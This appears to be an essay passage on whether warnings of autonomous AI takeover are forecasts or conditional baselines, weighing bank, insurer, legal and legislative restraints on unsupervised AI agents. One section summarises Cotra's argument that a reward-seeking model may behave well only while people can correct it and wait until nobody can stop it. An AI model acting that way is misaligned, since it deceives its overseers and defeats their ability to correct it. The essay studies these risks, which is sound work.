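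These baselines describe what would happen without deliberate efforts to prevent autonomous AI, so they can be accurate even if such efforts are made. They mislead only when someone reads them as predictions of what will happen.

### Four meanings of "effort"

"Deliberate effort" could mean any of these:

- **Motive:** someone acts in order to prevent this outcome.
- **Effect:** someone's action helps prevent it, whatever the reason for the action.
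- **Addition:** someone adds something to the institutions that already exist.
- **Sacrifice:** someone gives up more than self-interest would recommend.

Cotra uses more than one of these readings. The motive reading appears when Cotra expects that, if the world avoids a takeover, it will be because people became worried enough to adopt a strategy "specifically designed to reduce the risk of AI takeover". The addition reading appears when Cotra says the world probably needs safety and security measures beyond the baseline ones. A measure can fit the addition reading without fitting the motive reading. For example, Cotra's list of further measures includes better computer security at AI labs, so that a model cannot tamper with its own rewards, but a lab might make the same improvement only to stop a rival from stealing its models.

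Reading "deliberate effort" as a sacrifice fits the competition argument best. If companies drop supervision because doing so is profitable, only a company willing to lose money will keep it. In the earlier example of a $50,000 failure, review is a sacrifice for a deployer that pays for 30% of the harm, but not for one that pays for all of it.

Few people would defend the effect reading if asked to define effort, but they can easily adopt it by accident when a predicted danger does not occur and they look for what prevented it.

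### How the readings classify five restraints

No single measure could prevent the whole outcome, so the effect column below shows whether each one reduces unsupervised operation.

| Restraint | Motive | Effect | Addition | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank blocks agents to avoid fraud losses | No | Yes, where it recognises the agent | No | No |
| An insurer excludes AI losses it cannot price | No | Only if customers respond with more supervision | No | No |
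| Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight | Partly | Little before December 2027 | Yes | By lawmakers, perhaps |
| California sues OpenAI for deception and public nuisance | Partly | Only if OpenAI changes its practices | Not until a court orders something new | By the state, perhaps |
| Weil's damages charge companies for catastrophic risk | Yes | Not until lawmakers or courts adopt them | Yes | By lawmakers, perhaps |

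The banks' motive is the clearest. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase and other banks restricted agents for fear of unauthorised transactions and financial losses. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes similar worries about credentials, permissions and financial data. A bank would have these worries even if it were certain that AI would never seek power.

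Article 14 is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the outcome to be prevented is described. Its purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights in uses such as hiring and credit. EU lawmakers clearly acted to prevent machines from making important decisions that nobody can stop, but most of them probably weren't trying to prevent AI systems from pursuing distant goals. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how specifically people must have an outcome in mind for it to count as intended. Tieffenbach (2013) quotes this question in *Invisible-hand explanations* and doubts that it has a clear answer.

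California has mixed motives for its suit. The state wants penalties for misleading the public, but its complaint also quotes employees who fear a catastrophic loss of control. Anyone using the motive reading would have to decide how much of the state's motive must be preventing that loss of control for the suit to count as a deliberate effort.

The addition reading needs a fixed date, because without one every successful effort eventually becomes part of the default. When Karnofsky and Cotra wrote their essays in 2022, the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act, so Article 14 would have been an addition to the world they described. In an essay written in December 2026, it would be an existing law that takes effect later. The standard insurance exclusions have also become part of the default since January 2026.

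If a deliberate effort must involve a sacrifice, we have to specify which person or group makes it. A legislature that passes Article 14 of the EU AI Act may accept slower or more expensive services in return for human control, but a company that then complies to avoid a €15 million fine is acting only in its own interest.

The readings differ most on the bank's rule and Weil's proposal. The bank's rule already keeps some agents from working unsupervised, whether or not anyone there cares about AI takeover. Weil does care about takeover, but the proposal restrains nobody until a court or legislature adopts it. Someone who judges efforts by motive would therefore count Weil's proposal but not the bank's rule, and someone who judges by effect would do the opposite.

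### Whether the claim could turn out to be wrong

A claim that something will happen unless people make an effort is false only if nobody makes the effort and the thing still doesn't happen.

On the effect reading, that situation almost never arises. If autonomous AI with distant goals fails to appear, a defender of the claim can nearly always find an action that helped prevent it, such as a bank's rule, a jury's verdict or a clause in a client's contract, and count that as the effort. The claim would fail only if nothing stood in the companies' way and they still did not build such systems, perhaps because customers had no use for them. Nobody is likely to observe this, since every large economy has courts, insurers and banks, so the claim amounts to little more than saying that companies will build such systems unless something stops them.

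The motive reading makes the claim much easier to refute. Suppose that by 2032 every law aimed at AI takeover has failed to pass, but fraud rules, insurance exclusions and ordinary lawsuits have made unsupervised work unprofitable in most industries. The claim would be false if people supervised nearly all long tasks and nobody had required this out of fear of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted something close to this in their original essay, so under the motive reading they have a definite disagreement with the researchers who warn about competition.

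The evidence so far is inconclusive. Banks have restricted agents without worrying about AI takeover, but Waymo removed safety drivers from its cars despite bearing full liability. A convincing refutation would have to cover long office and research tasks, where review is most expensive and errors are hardest to find.

It would also have to cover long-term goals, because supervising long tasks more closely would not show what the agents were trying to achieve.

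Evidence of this kind affects the essays by Karnofsky and Cotra differently, because they assume that autonomy will grow. Karnofsky assumes that people keep pushing AI systems to be "more autonomous, more creative, more ambitious". If insurers and courts made that push unprofitable, his argument about where it leads would not apply. The same is true of Cotra's argument, which assumes that companies keep building the most powerful models they can. Liability could therefore make the world safer without refuting either argument, and neither argument shows that liability is too weak to do so.

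### Restraints that nobody planned

The competition argument describes a result that can occur even if nobody wants it. The qualifier "unless people make a deliberate effort" suggests that only a planned remedy can fix an unplanned problem, which social theorists have found reasons to doubt.

The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1936 that the unanticipated results of an action are not necessarily undesirable. He later distinguished a practice's manifest function, which its participants intend, from its latent function, which they neither intend nor recognise. One of his examples was the Hopi, a Native American people, whose rain ceremonies are meant to bring rain but also gather scattered members of the group and strengthen its identity. Similarly, a bank's block is meant to stop fraud, but it may also keep people in the habit of controlling their own payments.

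In 1978, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave a more exact account of "invisible-hand explanations", which show how a social pattern that looks designed can result from many people pursuing their own purposes. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes one of her main examples, a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Thirty-five white and 35 black people live in random order in a row of 70 houses. Each wants only to avoid being in the minority among the nearest houses, counting their own and four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this wish. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied and the row has split into six segregated clusters that nobody set out to create.

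**Example – A purchasing job with four checks**

A furniture company gives an AI agent a three-day job buying materials. The company's bank requires a person to approve each transfer. Its insurer covers large orders only if an employee signs off on them. A supplier's website prompts the buyer to confirm every purchase, and the client's contract requires approval of any change to the design.

Each of the four is protecting its own money. But the agent stops so often that the company assigns an employee to supervise it, even though nobody decided that long tasks need a supervisor.

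This pattern is less stable than Schelling's, in which households stay put because none wants to move again. The furniture company would like to get rid of the checks, and may move its account if another bank lets agents pay without approval. Competition could then weaken the bank's restraint, just as it weakens a deployer's.

Restraint can be unplanned even when people foresee it. Ullmann-Margalit's original account covered only people who neither foresee nor intend the overall pattern. Tieffenbach considers this too strict, because a person can know what an action will lead to without acting for that reason. A doctor, for example, may give a treatment knowing it will lead to the patient's death without intending to kill the patient. Likewise, a bank's chief executive could know a great deal about AI takeover, be glad that the bank's measures against fraud also block AI agents, and still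 have adopted them only to prevent fraud. Under the motive reading, whether an effort is deliberate should therefore depend on why people acted, not on how much they knew.

People can also get the result they wanted by a route they did not plan. Tieffenbach cites La Fontaine's fable of a father who tells his lazy sons that there is treasure buried in his field. They dig up the field and find nothing, but become rich because the digging has made the soil fertile. A legislature could similarly adopt Weil's damages to make developers more careful. Insurers might find the damages impossible to price and refuse to cover developers, who might then stop selling unsupervised agents. The legislature would have made a deliberate effort and got what it wanted, but not in the way it planned.

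### How long restraints last

Knowing how a restraint began does not show that it will last. Curren criticizes Ullmann-Margalit's theory for explaining a pattern's origin and its survival in the same way, and argues that survival needs a separate explanation of how the parts of the pattern keep it going. Ullmann-Margalit (1997) draws a similar distinction in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, between patterns that arise from many separate actions and patterns that survive by a kind of natural selection. She argues that conservatives who appeal to the invisible hand against social planners confuse the two. The banks' rules show that restraint can arise without a plan, but they are only months old and have not yet survived any real test.

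The reason for a restraint indicates when people are likely to drop it.

| Restraint | What would remove the reason for it |
|---|---|
| Bank's block | Agents cause less fraud than they bring in new business |
| Insurer's exclusion | Insurers have enough claims data to set a price |
| Article 14 | Lawmakers decide that the right to human oversight costs too much |
| California's suit | A settlement, or proof that OpenAI has fixed its tests |
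| Weil's damages | Experts conclude that the catastrophic risk is very small |

Suppose letting in AI agents would cost a bank $5 per customer in fraud each year and bring in $3 of new business. The bank would block them, but it would let them in if better agents cut the fraud to $2. Neither calculation includes the chance that agents do serious harm outside the bank's accounts.

Tieffenbach's main example of a change driven by costs is the end of slavery, which the eighteenth-century Scottish writer John Millar explained without reference to anyone who wanted to end it. In his account, conquest brought owners more slaves than they could house nearby and watch closely. Forcing distant workers to work became expensive, so owners began to pay them instead. But this reasoning works only where paying is cheaper than force. In Britain's Caribbean colonies, slavery continued until Parliament abolished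 it by an act of 1833, after a long campaign by abolitionists.

### The case for restraints without a safety motive

People can agree on these restraints even if they disagree about AI. Karnofsky notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%, but a bank can block an agent that might empty an account without settling on an estimate. The attorneys general of California and Florida, who belong to opposing parties, have both sued OpenAI.

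The evidence behind such restraints, such as a missing $50,000, is also easier to interpret than evidence about takeover, which Cotra expects could remain ambiguous for years. If researchers find less and less bad behaviour, optimists will conclude that the training works, and pessimists will suspect that the models have learned what the tests measure. Because powerful models would be so useful, companies and governments would be under pressure to accept the optimistic view.

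A safety motive doesn't guarantee that a restraint will last either. Several leading developers have weakened promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Wilbin, who interviewed Cotra for a podcast in October 2025, notes that AI companies intend to move resources to safety once AI starts to speed up its own development, but that none has committed a particular share of its AI labour to this. A bank may have a more dependable incentive for restraint, because it loses its own money if it lets agents in too early.

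### The case against relying on them

These restraints respond to losses that someone must pay for, and a reliable agent causes few such losses. Cotra argues that a model could be reliable in every way its developer can test and still be dangerous. A model that aims for high rewards has good reason to behave well while people can correct it. If the developer catches it misbehaving and penalises it, the model may learn to wait until no one can stop it. Cotra also expects this danger to increase as models get better at applying what they have learned to new situations, although this makes most everyday safety problems easier to solve.

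If Cotra is right, commercial restraints will weaken as the danger grows. Insurers would charge less for dangerous agents with clean records, the mistake described earlier, but across a whole industry at once. If Cotra is wrong, a reliable agent is probably a safe one, and dropping the restraint makes sense. Insurers can't use their claims data to settle this, because both sides expect claims to fall.

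Industry pressure is a problem for every kind of restraint, and a safety motive did not protect California's law on the most powerful AI models. The motive matters more once ordinary losses have fallen. A bank that blocked autonomous AI to avoid those losses then has no reason to keep the block, but someone who supported a restraint out of fear of an AI takeover still has a reason to defend it.

Motives other than safety can also have this advantage. For example, a job applicant's right to have a person who can overrule the machine remains even if the machine becomes more accurate. A restraint can survive after agents become reliable if the reason for it does not depend on how often they make ordinary mistakes. Article 14 meets this condition only in part, because it requires oversight in proportion to the risk, and regulators could accept lighter oversight of an agent that rarely fails.

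People who worry about AI takeover can also use commercial restraints while they last. A legislature could require human approval for large transfers now, when banks would support the rule, and keep the rule after their support ends. That would be a deliberate effort on the motive reading, and it would add little burden at first because banks already ask for human approval. The drawback is that humans might still be approving transfers long after agents had become better than people at spotting fraud, even if Cotra's fears turned out to be wrong.

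### Forecasts and advice

A forecaster should count restraints by their effect, whatever their motive, because a fraud department can block an agent just as a safety law can. The forecast can be refuted only if the forecaster says in advance which restraints to expect and how strong they will be. The motive still matters as evidence of how long each restraint will last.

For policy advice, a deliberate effort should mean one that adds to what existing institutions would do anyway. A government deciding whether to pass a new law needs to compare what would happen with that law to what would happen without it. Both scenarios have to include the laws and commercial restraints that are already on the way.

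**Example – Three numbers from one set of beliefs**

An analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will run autonomous AI with long-term goals if nothing restrains them. The analyst estimates that ordinary liability, insurance and bank rules would cut this chance to 50%, and that measures aimed at preventing the outcome would cut it to 20%, with or without the ordinary restraints. The analyst gives the ordinary restraints a 90% chance of being in place and the preventive measures a 30% chance, and treats the two as independent.

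| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What happens with no restraint at all? | Assumed | 80% |
| What happens without safety measures? | 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% | 53% |
| What will happen? | 0.7 × 53% + 0.3 × 20% | About 43% |

The analyst could accurately say "80% unless people make an effort" or "53% unless people make an effort", depending on what "effort" means. The 80% applies to a world that the analyst considers only 7% likely. Someone who wants a forecast needs the 43% estimate. A government considering the safety measures needs to know that they would reduce the risk by 33 percentage points, from 53% to 20%. Starting from 80% would make the reduction look nearly twice as large.

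A baseline assumption written for advice can easily end up in a forecast. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the next few years of AI, imagines an agent trained similarly to the one in Cotra's essay. A forecaster can borrow Cotra's description of the training, but has to replace the assumption about safety effort with an estimate of how much effort companies will make. Cotra gives one reason to expect little effort, which is that the least cautious companies may set the pace if companies race.

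Warnings create a further difficulty, because people may act on them. Merton observed that a public prediction can change the events it describes. His example was Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer as wealth became concentrated. The prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed the trend. If warnings about AI lead governments to require supervision, and autonomous AI with distant goals never appears, the warnings will look mistaken to anyone who forgets that they were conditional. Nor could anyone claim that the warnings were right without showing that the new rules had achieved more than banks, insurers and courts would have achieved anyway.
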